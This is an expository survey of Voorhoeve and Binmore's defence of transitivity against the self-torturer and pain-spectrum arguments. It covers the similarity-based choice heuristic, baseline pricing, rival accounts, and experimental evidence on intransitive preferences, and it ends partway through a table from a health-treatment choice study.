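# Voorhoeve and Binmore on transitivity, spectrum arguments and similarity-based choice

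## Transitivity and the two kinds of case brought against it

A ranking is transitive if, whenever one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is also better than the third. Economists and philosophers usually assume that both "better than" and a rational person's preferences are transitive. Since the late 1980s a few philosophers have argued that transitivity fails for certain long series of options, where judgements about each small step conflict with the judgement about the first and last options. In Warren Quinn's series, a person accepts money for turning up a pain dial. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin use series of pains that grow milder and longer. Alex Voorhoeve, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, and Ken Binmore, an economist at University College London, defend transitivity. They argue that the judgements that seem to violate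 it come either from a mistaken description of the case or from a mental shortcut that leads people to ignore small differences.

### Cycles and what hangs on them

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who has three possible contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B, because the higher rank costs her only $500, and she prefers B to C for the same reason. But she prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. Her preferences form a cycle, a chain of strict rankings that returns to its start. Acyclicity is the condition that preferences contain no cycles.

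Acyclicity is weaker than transitivity. Suppose the academic still prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C. Her preferences violate transitivity, which requires her to prefer A to C, but they contain no cycle because she does not prefer C to A.

Strictly, a relation is intransitive only if, whenever A bears it to B and B bears it to C, A does not bear it to C. "Is the mother of" is an example. Carlson notes in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* that nobody in this debate thinks "better than" is intransitive in this sense. An intransitivist holds only that "all things considered better than" is not always transitive, which one genuine exception would prove.

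A single exception to transitivity would still matter, because people use rankings to assign values and make choices. Suppose each contract had a numerical value v, with better contracts getting higher numbers. The academic's cycle would then require v(A) > v(B) > v(C) > v(A), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. Without transitivity, therefore, we cannot rank the options by giving each one a number. Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, a review of a book by Temkin, puts more weight on a practical consequence. Every option in a cycle is worse than some other option, so a person who refuses ever to choose something worse than an available alternative cannot choose any of them. He calls such situations "dead ends".

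Ordinary shopping also relies on transitivity. In *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste*, Temkin (2014) describes a buyer who has narrowed the choice to seven cars and test-drives them two at a time, dropping the loser after each comparison. Six comparisons are enough to find the best car, but only if a car that lost to A cannot be better than a car that beats A. Kraut, in a review of Temkin's 2012 book *Rethinking the Good*, is less worried than Temkin about the practical damage from intransitivity. He suggests that someone who meets a cycle can fall back on a second-best criterion that ranks the options. For example, a person buying one of three baseball teams that beat each other in a cycle could choose by runs scored.

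The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. In Gustafsson's story the academic begins with contract A. The dean offers to exchange it for C if she slips him $20. She prefers C, so she pays. For another $20 he exchanges C for B, and for a third $20 he exchanges B for A. She now has contract A again but has lost $60, and the dean can repeat the offers.

One obvious reply is that if she knows all three offers are coming, she can avoid the loss by reasoning backwards. At the last offer she would pay to swap B for A, so accepting B at the second offer would leave her with A minus the fees. She prefers C to that, so she will take C at the first offer and stop. Gustafsson concedes the point and changes the order of the offers. Now the dean first offers her A at a price. If she declines, he offers B, and if she declines that too, he lets her choose between C and the A she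 already has. At the final choice she would take C. At the offer before it she would therefore take B, because she prefers B to C. Her opening choice is therefore between A at a price and B, and for a small enough price she prefers A. So even with full foresight, she pays for a contract she could have kept for free by declining every offer.

Temkin denies that being open to a money pump is a sufficient reason to call someone irrational, and Voorhoeve is sympathetic to this view. Voorhoeve's 2013 review relies instead on the dead ends to defend transitivity.

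Transitivity is also one of the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Under that theory a person ranks prospects (probability distributions over outcomes) by their expected utility: she likes X at least as much as Y exactly when Σ p_X(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o)·u(o), where p gives the probability of each outcome o and u its utility. For prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, the theory follows from transitivity together with three further axioms:

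- Completeness: of any two prospects, she likes at least one as much as the other.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she still prefers X after mixing each with the same chance of some third prospect.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y for certain.

Saving transitivity is therefore not enough to establish the theory. Voorhoeve doubts that rationality demands completeness, although he defends continuity against Temkin. Gustafsson thinks money pumps support completeness, transitivity and independence, but he finds only a near money pump in support of continuity.

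### The self-torturer

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, described a person who wears a portable device that passes an electric current through the body. Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, call her Alice. The dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (no current) to 1,000. Alice is first allowed to experiment with it freely. She finds that she can distinguish settings that are far enough apart but feels no difference in comfort between adjacent settings. The current does her no harm apart from the discomfort.

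Starting from 0, she may turn the dial up by one setting each week, and each turn earns her $10,000. She may stop whenever she likes, but she can never turn it back down, so she will live with whatever pain she has reached for the rest of her life. Each week she seems to have the same reason to turn it again, since she would gain $10,000 for a change she cannot feel. If she does this for a thousand weeks, she will have $10 million and pain so excruciating that she would give back all the money to return to 0. She therefore prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000 over 999, but she also prefers 0 to 1,000, so her preferences form a cycle of 1,001 settings.

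Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, gives a more familiar example of this pattern. A smoker would, for each cigarette, rather quit after it than before it, but would also rather quit at once than never quit. Quinn rejected the idea that a rational person treats every moment as a fresh start, but he did not think Alice's preferences were foolish. He recommended that she choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it, even if she would prefer one more turn when she gets there.

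The case resembles the sorites paradox. A man with a full head of hair is not bald, and losing one hair never turns a man who is not bald into a bald one. Applying the second statement often enough leads to the false conclusion that a man with no hair is not bald. Most theorists of vagueness blame the general premise that one hair can never matter. Alice's "one more setting makes no difference" sounds much like that premise, but philosophers disagree about whether her reasoning has the same structure. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, reports that Luke Elson regards it as a true sorites, while Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman do not, because her question at each step is whether $10,000 makes up for the turn, and not merely whether the pain has become unbearable.

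### The pain spectrum

Rachels's series runs in the opposite direction, with each step looking like a change for the worse and the end looking better than the beginning. Rachels (1998), in *Counterexamples to the Transitivity of Being Better Than*, asks the reader to compare these possible experiences of a single person:

- A: 1 year of excruciating agony.
- B: a slightly milder pain than A's, lasting 100 years.
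- C: a slightly milder pain than B's, lasting 10,000 years.
- D: a slightly milder pain than C's, lasting 1 million years.
- The series continues in the same way, through twenty-five steps in all.
- Y: a slightly milder pain than X's, lasting 10^48 years.
- Z: a slightly milder pain than Y's, lasting 10^50 years and at each moment only slightly worse than being unconscious.

B seems worse than A, since a hundredfold increase in duration more than offsets a slight drop in intensity. C seems worse than B for the same reason, and so on to Z. By transitivity, Z would be worse than A. Rachels replies that A, a year of agony, is so terrible that Z is not worse, despite its length. That is enough to break transitivity, but he also believes that Z is better than A, which turns the series into a cycle.

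One objection is that a stepwise argument like this is just another sorites. Rachels answers that a single hair in a sorites makes no difference, whereas each of his steps changes the pain and makes the outcome worse. A more natural worry is that Z lasts 10^50 years, vastly longer than the universe has existed, and nobody has dependable instincts about such a length. Rachels has a second series that fits into a single day. It begins with five minutes of agonizing migraine, then ten minutes of a somewhat milder headache. After eight steps that each roughly double the duration, it ends with a day-long headache only slightly worse than unconsciousness. Most of the migraine sufferers he talked to preferred the long mild headache to the five minutes of migraine. He thinks this example may be his best evidence that transitivity is not true by definition.

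Temkin, who credits Rachels with the original idea, uses different examples. In a 1996 version, the series starts with two years of torture within a very long life, doubles the duration at each step, and comes down to the discomfort of a hangnail. His later version ends with mosquito bites. A person can have either a very long life with fifteen bites a month and two years of torture (the memory of which a pill then wipes out), or an equally long life with no torture and sixteen bites a month. Temkin has put this choice to thousands of people at lectures. He estimates that over 95 per cent prefer the extra bite, however long the lives, and that about as many say a pain is better than a slightly milder one lasting two, three or five times as long. But he asked about the milder, longer pain in general terms, without specifying intensities or durations, so the answers do not show that anyone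 has gone through a fully described series and kept the same preference at every step.

Both philosophers rely on three claims, which Carlson sets out in roughly this form:

1. For any unpleasant experience, whatever its intensity and duration, it is better to have that experience than one that is only a little less intense but lasts much longer.
2. There is a series of distinguishable unpleasant experiences that runs from extreme pain to very mild discomfort.
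3. Very mild discomfort for any length of time is better than extreme pain for a significant time.

The series starts with torture, and each step makes the pain slightly less intense but much longer. If "better than" is transitive, the torture is better than the mild discomfort at the end, and claim 3 is false. Anyone who accepts all three claims must therefore reject transitivity, provided that the series reaches mild discomfort in a finite number of steps. Rachels rejects it. Temkin did too for many years, but by 2014 he thought he had put the point too strongly. He now presents the argument as a proof that four attractive beliefs cannot all be true, and leaves open which to reject.

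### Preference and betterness

Quinn's puzzle concerns rational preference, meaning what it makes sense for Alice to want and do. Quinn denied that rational preference is always transitive, but according to Asgeirsson he still held that "better than" is transitive. Rachels and Temkin use the pain spectrum to make a claim about betterness itself, or which of two outcomes is worse for the person who lives through it, regardless of what anyone wants.

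Yet their evidence consists largely of preferences. To decide whether five minutes of migraine are at least as bad as a day of mild headache, Rachels asks which the reader would rather have. He then excludes motives that have nothing to do with how bad the pain is. He stipulates that the sufferer spends the remaining hours unconscious, so that nobody chooses the migraine to keep the rest of the day free. He also rules out choosing it to avoid hours of dread. If people who know both sorts of pain still prefer the longer and milder one, he takes that as good evidence that it is not worse. The inference is reasonable, but it makes the case against transitivity only as strong as those preferences. An opponent can weaken the case by showing that people misjudge one of the comparisons, without proving that "better than" is transitive.

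In discussing the money pump, Rachels writes that "a rational person will not always prefer what is better." Someone who holds X and knows that Z is better may sensibly refuse to trade when Y is also on offer and the trades would go in a circle. This is compatible with his use of preferences as evidence of betterness, since he relies only on what people prefer when no other option is available. Chrisoula Andreou has more recently taken a related position. According to Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, Andreou allows that rational people can have disorderly preferences and holds that they must sometimes choose against them to avoid defeating their own ends.

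Voorhoeve and Binmore's replies were published over a decade, and they do not all make the same argument. *Defending Transitivity against Zeno's Paradox* (Binmore and Voorhoeve 2003) answers Rachels and Temkin by comparing their argument to Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. The 2006 paper in *Erkenntnis* discusses only the self-torturer. It is the first of these papers to use the similarity heuristic, the shortcut of ignoring a dimension on which two options look alike and choosing by the dimension on which they differ. Voorhoeve, writing alone, extended that diagnosis to the pain spectrum in *Heuristics and Biases in a Purported Counter-Example to the Acyclicity of "Better Than"* (2008) and again in his 2013 review of Temkin's book.

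## Voorhoeve and Binmore's argument about the self-torturer

Anyone who defends transitivity must say that at least one of Alice's preferences is a mistake. Voorhoeve and Binmore think a defender must do more than point out that her preferences form a cycle, so they try to find the mistake, explain why people make it and offer a method for avoiding it. Quinn believed that a standard rational choice theorist would have to tell Alice to turn the dial every week. Voorhoeve and Binmore reply that such a theorist would tell her to reconsider her preferences, because they form a cycle.

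Voorhoeve and Binmore discuss two versions of the case. In Quinn's original, Alice cannot feel the effect of a single turn. In Erik Carlson's revised version, a turn may increase her pain slightly, but the money seems to outweigh the extra pain every time.

### Steps that Alice cannot feel

Suppose Alice experiments with the dial and records how she feels at each setting, using phrases such as "no discomfort", "mild pain" or "great pain". Because of random processes in her nervous system, the same setting may produce different entries on different occasions. Her record for a setting is therefore a distribution, the share of entries at each level of discomfort. Voorhoeve and Binmore say that two settings "feel the same" to Alice when their distributions are identical. The idea of such a record comes from a 1997 paper by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy.

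On this definition, Quinn's description contradicts itself. Alice feels no discomfort at setting 0. If 0 and 1 feel the same, she feels none at 1. If 1 and 2 feel the same, she feels none at 2, and so on up to 1,000, where she is supposed to be in excruciating pain. So at least one turn of the dial must change how often she feels some level of discomfort. Smaller increments of current would not remove the contradiction, because the argument does not depend on their size.

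Voorhoeve and Binmore argue that this does not require Alice to have superhuman senses. They give the example of a meter that registers only whole kilovolts. If someone raises the voltage from zero in tiny steps, the meter reads 0 for a long time and then, at some step, reads 1. Limited powers of discrimination therefore do not imply that some changes are too small ever to make a noticeable difference, an idea that Voorhoeve and Binmore trace to a 1956 paper by Duncan Luce.

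Alice may still be unable to tell two adjacent settings apart when she compares only those two. Suppose that when she comes straight from 0, she reports "great pain" 51 per cent of the time and "very great pain" 49 per cent of the time at setting 750, and the reverse at 751. When she moves back and forth between 750 and 751, the current she has just felt affects what she feels next, and she reports each level of pain exactly half the time at both settings. This hides the difference between them. Memory could also hide it. If her memory of the last setting always shifts towards what she feels now, she will always believe that nothing has changed. Neither effect prevents her pain from rising as she moves up the dial.

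Quinn wanted more than this, namely settings that Alice could not tell apart even by comparing each with a third. Tenenbaum and Raffman quote his wish in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012). They reject Voorhoeve and Binmore's solution to the puzzle but agree with them that such a case is logically impossible, because it would make setting 0 indistinguishable from setting 1,000.

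Quinn may need only isolated comparisons. Tenenbaum and Raffman suggest that Alice might care only about how she feels right now, and that she feels no difference now between two neighbouring settings just because she would describe them differently on other occasions. That would be a good point if she were choosing how to spend the next minute, but she is choosing a current for the rest of her life. If one setting brings very great pain for an extra hour in every hundred, she is worse off there, even if she notices nothing when she moves the dial back and forth. Isolated comparisons can explain why she thinks a turn is harmless, but they don't guarantee that it is.

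The contradiction shows only that some turn does harm, not that any turn does as much harm as $10,000 does good. In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016), Elson calls the move to perceptible steps "a substantial weakening of the Puzzle". Tenenbaum and Raffman think the puzzle remains even with perceptible steps, because most people would accept slightly more pain for a large sum and would also choose poverty over lasting agony.

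### Steps that cost a little

In the revised version, each setting is a package of money and expected pain. At setting 10 in Voorhoeve and Binmore's example, Alice has $100,000 and feels no discomfort 82 per cent of the time and slight discomfort the other 18 per cent. At setting 11 she has $110,000, and the figures are 81 and 19 per cent. She reasons that the extra discomfort is very slight while $10,000 is a great benefit, so she turns the dial. This description is consistent, so any mistake must lie in how she evaluates the settings.

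Money may matter less to her as she grows richer, so that eventually another $10,000 is not worth the pain, as Arntzenius and McCarthy argue. But Voorhoeve and Binmore, like their critics, point out that the experimenters could pay her more for the later turns.

Voorhoeve and Binmore's own diagnosis is that Alice is using the similarity heuristic. They adopt a description of it by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, who, like the psychologist Amos Tversky before him, studied how people simplify choices between options with several dimensions. A person comparing two packages of pain and money goes through three stages:

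1. Look for dominance. If one package has both less pain and more money, choose it.
2. Look for similarity. If the packages are similar in one dimension only, ignore that dimension and choose by the other.
3. If neither stage settles the choice, use some other criterion.

They show how this can produce a cycle with an example adapted from Tversky. An employer scores three job applicants on intelligence and experience, where ε is a small unit:

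| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2ε | 6ε |
| y | 3ε | 4ε |
| z | 4ε | 2ε |

Two scores count as similar if they differ by no more than ε. If the employer reaches the last stage, she picks the more intelligent applicant. No applicant is better than another in both dimensions, so the employer can never choose by dominance.

The difference in intelligence between x and y is ε, so she ignores it. The difference in experience is 2ε, so she picks x, who has more experience. The gaps between y and z are the same, so she picks y. But x and z differ by 2ε in intelligence and 4ε in experience. Neither difference is small enough to ignore, so she goes to the last stage and picks z. She has chosen x over y, y over z and z over x. The differences in intelligence that she ignored in the first two choices add up to the difference that decided the third.

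Alice does the same with pain. When she compares settings 10 and 11, she treats the pain as similar and the money as different, so she prefers 11. She ignores the difference in pain in this way in all thousand comparisons between neighbouring settings. But she cannot ignore it when she compares 0 and 1,000, because both the pain and the money differ greatly. She prefers 0 because the pain matters more to her.

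Voorhoeve and Binmore cite Rubinstein's 1990 result that the heuristic can produce transitive preferences when options have two dimensions, but only under very restrictive conditions on what counts as similar and on the criterion used in the last stage. In 1998 Xavier Vilà showed that with three or more dimensions, any attempt to rank options by similarity generates intransitivities. Alice's options have only two dimensions, but her preferences still form a cycle if she treats every neighbouring pair as similar in pain and different in money, and prefers option 0 to option 1,000.

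### When the shortcut becomes a mistake

Voorhoeve and Binmore think the heuristic is often sensible. People judge differences more easily than absolute amounts. If one option is slightly better in every dimension, comparing the options dimension by dimension shows this at once, whereas evaluating each option overall might hide it. People also find it easier to compare pain with pain and money with money than pain with money. With the heuristic, Alice never has to ask whether $10,000 is worth the extra discomfort. The heuristic rarely causes mistakes in everyday situations, so people rarely discover its weakness.

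Alice's situation does exploit it. Voorhoeve and Binmore say that using the heuristic there is a mistake, provided that she has a reliable alternative that does not take too much time or effort. They point out that she ends up badly off if she follows her initial ranking. Quinn would agree, but he wanted her to make a plan, not to change her preferences. A more direct reason to distrust the preferences is that they depend on how the options are presented. Alice gets one ranking if she compares each setting with its neighbour and another if she compares each with setting 0. This violates what Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the principle of invariance, which requires a ranking to stay the same when only the description changes.

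When Tversky's subjects learned that their choices were intransitive, they also typically thought they had made "a mistake somewhere". Voorhoeve and Binmore add that such people may not know where the mistake is, and may feel drawn to the same choices again.

### Pricing the settings

Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest baseline pricing as a remedy. For each setting, Alice asks how much money she would have to receive at setting 0 to be indifferent between staying there and moving to the other setting. She prices the settings in an order that makes each one clearly different from the one before, so she cannot use the heuristic.

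Suppose she would need to receive $60,000 for staying at 0 to be as good as moving to 11. Suppose she would also pay up to $50,000 to stay at 0 instead of moving to 749, where she would have $7.49 million but would always be in great or very great pain. The price of setting 11 is then $60,000 and the price of setting 749 is minus $50,000, so 11 is better than 749. The best setting is the one with the highest price.

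These prices imply that some of Alice's preferences between neighbours are wrong. From 11 to 749 her price falls by $110,000 over 738 turns, an average of about $149 a turn. So at least one of those turns must make her worse off, although she originally preferred to take every one. Pricing is unlikely to show exactly which turns do so, since few people could value a lifetime of discomfort to within a few hundred dollars, but it is more likely to give her a range of good stopping points. As Voorhoeve and Binmore note, the method also fails for settings close to the baseline. If one of those might be the best, she should price it from a baseline further away.

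She can check the result by comparing 11 with 749 directly, since they are too far apart for the heuristic to apply. She can also price both settings again from setting 1,000, where she has $10 million. Suppose she would need another $2 million for staying there to be as good as moving to 11, but only another $500,000 for it to be as good as moving to 749. Setting 11 again ranks higher. The gap has grown from $110,000 to $1.5 million, but only the order matters for this check.

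If her answers conflict, Alice should ask how she reached each one, decide which she trusts more and revise until they agree. Voorhoeve and Binmore compare this to Leonard Savage's response when his choices contradicted his own axioms for rational choice under uncertainty. The economist Maurice Allais had asked him to choose between gambles in two situations. Savage admitted that his first choices still attracted him, but he restated the problem in a way he thought better, chose again and regarded the change as correcting an error. The example may not persuade someone who doubts transitivity, because Savage already accepted the axioms that his first choices broke.

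The prices also give such a person no reason to accept transitivity. Any set of numbers has a transitive order, whatever preferences lie behind it. Ranking settings by price also assumes transitivity. For Alice, setting 11 is as good as setting 0 with an extra $60,000. Setting 0 with an extra $60,000 is better than setting 0 with $50,000 less, which is as good as setting 749. She can conclude that 11 is better than 749 only by chaining these comparisons.

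Agreement between baselines is better evidence, because someone with cyclic preferences could fail that test. If the employer in the earlier example ranked the applicants by how each compared with a baseline applicant, the order would change with the baseline. With x as the baseline, z would come first and y last. With y as the baseline, x would come first and z last, and with z as the baseline, y would come first and x last. If Alice got the same order from every baseline, that would suggest she has a stable valuation of the settings.

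But the figures in the example are hypothetical, and Voorhoeve and Binmore concede that the self-torturer's answers may conflict. They also exclude the cases where conflicts are most likely, namely settings near the baseline and any presentation that would tempt her to use the heuristic. If her remaining answers agreed, that would show that her preferences between distant settings are consistent with one another. To show that her preferences between neighbouring settings are wrong, Voorhoeve and Binmore also need their psychological claim that she forms those preferences by ignoring the pain.

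### Whether any single turn is a mistake

Tenenbaum and Raffman think that Alice can go wrong over the whole series without making a mistake at any particular turn. They defend a principle they call Non-Segmentation, on which Alice must stop before the last setting when she faces the whole series. If she faced any one turn on its own, though, she would be allowed, and perhaps required, to take the money.

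They support this with the case of Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as the pain at some setting on the dial. Trustworthy experimenters offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will worsen his back by an amount he cannot feel. It seems he may accept, even if he would have stopped turning the dial before that setting. On Voorhoeve and Binmore's view, however, there must be some turn that Alice should refuse even as a one-off offer. White (2015) points out in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that anyone who defends the standard theory against Quinn's puzzle has to reject Non-Segmentation.

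Voorhoeve and Binmore could reply that the similarity heuristic also explains the judgement about Barry, since his pain barely changes and the money is substantial. Tenenbaum and Raffman find the heuristic diagnosis implausible because people usually correct biases of this kind once they see the resulting cycle, whereas people who understand Alice's problem still do not revise their preferences, or do not know how to. This objection is not decisive, because Voorhoeve and Binmore expect the original choices to remain attractive and offer pricing as a way to revise them.

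The other objection is harder to answer. A heuristic can give the wrong answer only if there is a right one. But Alice's preferences are supposed to determine her rate of exchange between pain and money, not to estimate some independent rate. The best reply is probably that someone using the heuristic has not set a rate, because she drops the pain from the comparison without weighing it against $10,000. This reply does not cover a person who weighs the two and still takes the money every time.

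Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution begins with what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. No particular session of typing is needed to finish the book, but someone who always finds something better to do will never finish it. Alice has two such projects, living a relatively pain-free life and making enough money. She must act over time in a way that achieves both, so she is permitted to refuse the money at some turns even though she would prefer to take it. If she ends up in agony, her conduct as a whole is irrational, although no single choice was. Barry faces only one choice, so his project of avoiding pain is not at stake in the same way and he should take the money.

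The account also covers a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Every choice is then alike, and Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that under the standard theory, a smoker with stable preferences must smoke either always or never. Yet it seems rational to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit. This is more of a problem for expected utility theory than for transitivity, because a person who ranks a lifetime total of five cigarettes above every other total can have transitive preferences.

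A blog post, *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), objects that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague. If Alice simply wants less pain, she isn't aiming for a sufficiently pain-free life, and every turn has a downside to weigh against the money. Elson builds a model on this idea, in which each turn adds 5 units of utility from money and increases the disutility of the pain by about a third. Alice's net utility peaks at setting 10, so she should stop there. With real preferences the peak is vague, and Elson thinks she should stop somewhere in the region where it is unclear which setting is best. He therefore agrees with Voorhoeve and Binmore that not every turn is worth taking, but he treats the puzzle as a sorites. The two diagnoses are compatible, since vagueness could explain why nobody can identify the first bad turn, and similarity could explain why every turn looks good.

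Asgeirsson replies to Elson that the puzzle is not a true sorites. In a sorites, people accept the later steps only because they follow from the earlier ones, whereas Alice has an independent reason to take each turn, because it maximizes her expected utility. But Voorhoeve and Binmore dispute this, because they think she has judged each turn without properly counting the pain.

White accepts Non-Segmentation but finds Tenenbaum and Raffman's account incomplete. Suppose radiation is leaking near a writer's office. Working there would help with her article, but she could write it just as well at home, and staying will probably shorten her life. Her project cannot make it reasonable to stay, so Tenenbaum and Raffman need to say when a project permits someone to give up a better option. An obvious rule is that nobody should give up a substantial gain for an action that makes no appreciable difference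 to any project, but under that rule Alice should take the money every time.

White proposes that Alice should choose as if she had made a sensible plan at the start, whether or not she did. Unlike Quinn's advice to stick to a plan, this applies even if Alice never makes one. To decide which plans are sensible, White borrows Carlson's rule that she should stop at the highest setting that is preferable to every lower one. If Alice cannot tell which setting that is, she can compare settings at wider intervals, such as every 50. If 300 is better than all the lower settings in that series but 350 is not, she should stop at 300.

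White thinks Alice's mistake is to judge each setting only against the one before it, so that her baseline keeps shifting. Voorhoeve and Binmore's diagnosis is close to this, and both remedies rely on comparing distant settings. But Voorhoeve and Binmore want Alice to revise her preferences until they are transitive, whereas White would let her keep preferring 301 to 300 and still require her to stop at 300.

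## Experiments on whether people choose by similarity

Voorhoeve and Binmore's diagnosis of the self-torturer depends on the psychological claim that people often ignore a dimension on which two options look alike. The best-known evidence for this claim comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969).

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky used five gambles, the first of which, a, offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance of winning by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, ending with e, an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Tversky showed each gamble on a card that gave the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so the chances in neighbouring gambles looked much the same. He expected some people to choose between neighbours by the prize, and between a and e by the chance of winning. Anyone who does this prefers a to b, b to c, c to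 d, d to e, and e to a, which is a cycle.

He first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices leaned towards this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose between every pair 20 times. One picked a over b in 75 per cent of trials, b over c in 85 per cent, c over d in 80 per cent and d over e in 85 per cent, yet picked e over a in 85 per cent.

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity. This requires that someone who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time. Six of the eight students violated it, five of them significantly by his analysis, and every violation was in the predicted direction. But he had chosen these eight for their earlier answers, so six out of eight is a poor estimate of how common cycles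 are. If the ten he dropped would not have cycled, six out of 18 is a better one.

One student's explanation closely matches the similarity heuristic. When the difference between two gambles was small, he said, "I would pick the one with the higher payoff", and when it was big he went by the probability. Tversky also tested 36 other undergraduates with different spacings of the gambles. With the original gambles, 13 of them met the screening criterion. Only six did when he doubled the gaps between the chances, and eight when he shrank the gaps between the prizes. The similarity heuristic would explain both drops, but so would ordinary weighing of prizes against chances, since each change makes the gamble with the larger prize less attractive compared with the other.

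In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants rated on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Fifteen of 36 students passed a similar screening, and about 31 per cent of their triples of choices were intransitive, against an expected 20 per cent if weak stochastic transitivity held. Tversky's instructions probably encouraged intransitive choices. He told the students that intellectual ability would naturally matter most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which almost invited them to disregard small differences in intellectual ability.

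One student in this experiment said he had made "a mistake somewhere", a remark that Voorhoeve and Binmore treat as typical. When Tversky explained the threshold rule to him, the student called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

### Cycles or changing preferences

A violation of weak stochastic transitivity does not prove that anyone has cyclic preferences, as Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They imagine a professor who always meets her student at whichever of two places is nearer to her classroom. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and by distance the meeting places rank ABC on the first day, BCA on the second and CAB on the third. Over many weeks she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time, even though her ranking is transitive every day.

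Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a test that allows preferences to change between trials. If a person has some transitive ranking at every moment, then

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

If someone's preferences change but are always transitive, she ranks x over z whenever she ranks x over y and y over z. So the probability that she chooses x over y, plus the probability that she chooses y over z, minus the probability that she chooses x over z, cannot exceed 1. The professor passes this test, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. The Tversky student described above chose a over d 45 per cent of the time, d over e 85 per cent and a over e 15 per cent, which gives 1.15. But with only 20 trials per pair, someone with changing transitive preferences could easily produce such figures by chance. Only one of Tversky's eight students failed the test by a clearly significant margin.

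Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students at the University of Illinois, updating the prizes to 2007 dollars. One student failed significantly, and did so again with a second set of cash gambles. No student failed significantly when the prizes were things like coffees and film rentals.

These results show that transitive preferences that change could have produced most of the choices, but not that they did. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, gives an example in which a third of a group prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, another third has the reverse cycle, and the rest have transitive preferences. The group's choices can pass both tests even though two thirds of its members have cyclic preferences.

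Birnbaum prefers to ask every question twice so that he can estimate from people's inconsistent answers how often they make errors on each question, assuming their real preferences stay the same. He applied this method to data from Butler and Pogrebna's *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2018), in which 100 people were given 11 sets of three lotteries. In one set, X pays £15, £15 or £3 with equal probability, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5 with equal probability. X beats Y with probability 2/3, Y beats Z with probability 2/3, and Z beats X with probability 5/9, so anyone who always picks the likelier winner will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

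Birnbaum found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the 11 sets, but they ran in the opposite direction. In the set just described, 26 people preferred Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z on both occasions, and nobody repeated the likelier-winner cycle. He estimated that, on average across all 11 sets, 18 per cent of people had the reverse cycle. Butler's reply, *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?* (2020), accepted the point about direction, but said that he and Pogrebna had not committed themselves to one and that the reanalysis largely supported their findings. The lotteries seem to produce real cycles in a minority of people. But Butler and Pogrebna did not design them to test similarity, so they provide little evidence about whether the heuristic causes the cycles.

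Other work on gambles counts against the simplest version of the heuristic. Tversky designed his gambles around a rule on which a person decides by the second dimension whenever the difference on the first falls below a threshold. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fit any rule of this kind. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, compared two explanations of cycles using Tversky's data and four replications. On the first, a person's preference flips abruptly once two gambles are far enough apart, as it would if she ignored small differences in the odds. On the second, she weighs every difference, but the relative weight she gives to prize and probability changes gradually as the gap widens.

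For 41 of the 116 participants (35 per cent), the data strongly supported models that allow cycles. (The 116 include 26 people who were screened out of two of the studies and whose data have not survived.) The weighing model did better for 31 of those 41, and the threshold model for only four. So a sizeable minority may well have cyclic preferences over Tversky's gambles, but most of them seem to give small differences some weight, though too little to prevent a cycle.

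Voorhoeve and Binmore can only say that Alice has set no rate of exchange between pain and money if she leaves the pain out of her decision entirely.

### Saving many people or fewer

Most experiments on similarity have used gambles, and researchers have inferred the heuristic from inconsistent choices. In *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments*, Voorhoeve, Stefánsson and Wallace (2018) wanted a case where the heuristic would also lead people to choices that no standard theory of justice supports.

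They recruited 82 people at University College London and asked which of two groups the National Health Service should treat. The patients were in their mid-thirties, and treatment would return them to perfect health. A scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health) showed each group's well-being without treatment, and the experimenters told subjects that an increase of a given size benefited a person equally anywhere on the scale. Subjects went through 16 choices three times in random order. The analysis covers 79 people, leaving out three who repeatedly chose an option that was worse in every respect.

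The main options were these:

| Option | Well-being if untreated | Gain per person | People treated | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 48 | 2.40 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.09 | 27 | 2.43 |
| C | 0.87 | 0.13 | 19 | 2.47 |
| D | 0.83 | 0.17 | 15 | 2.55 |
| E | 0.78 | 0.22 | 12 | 2.64 |

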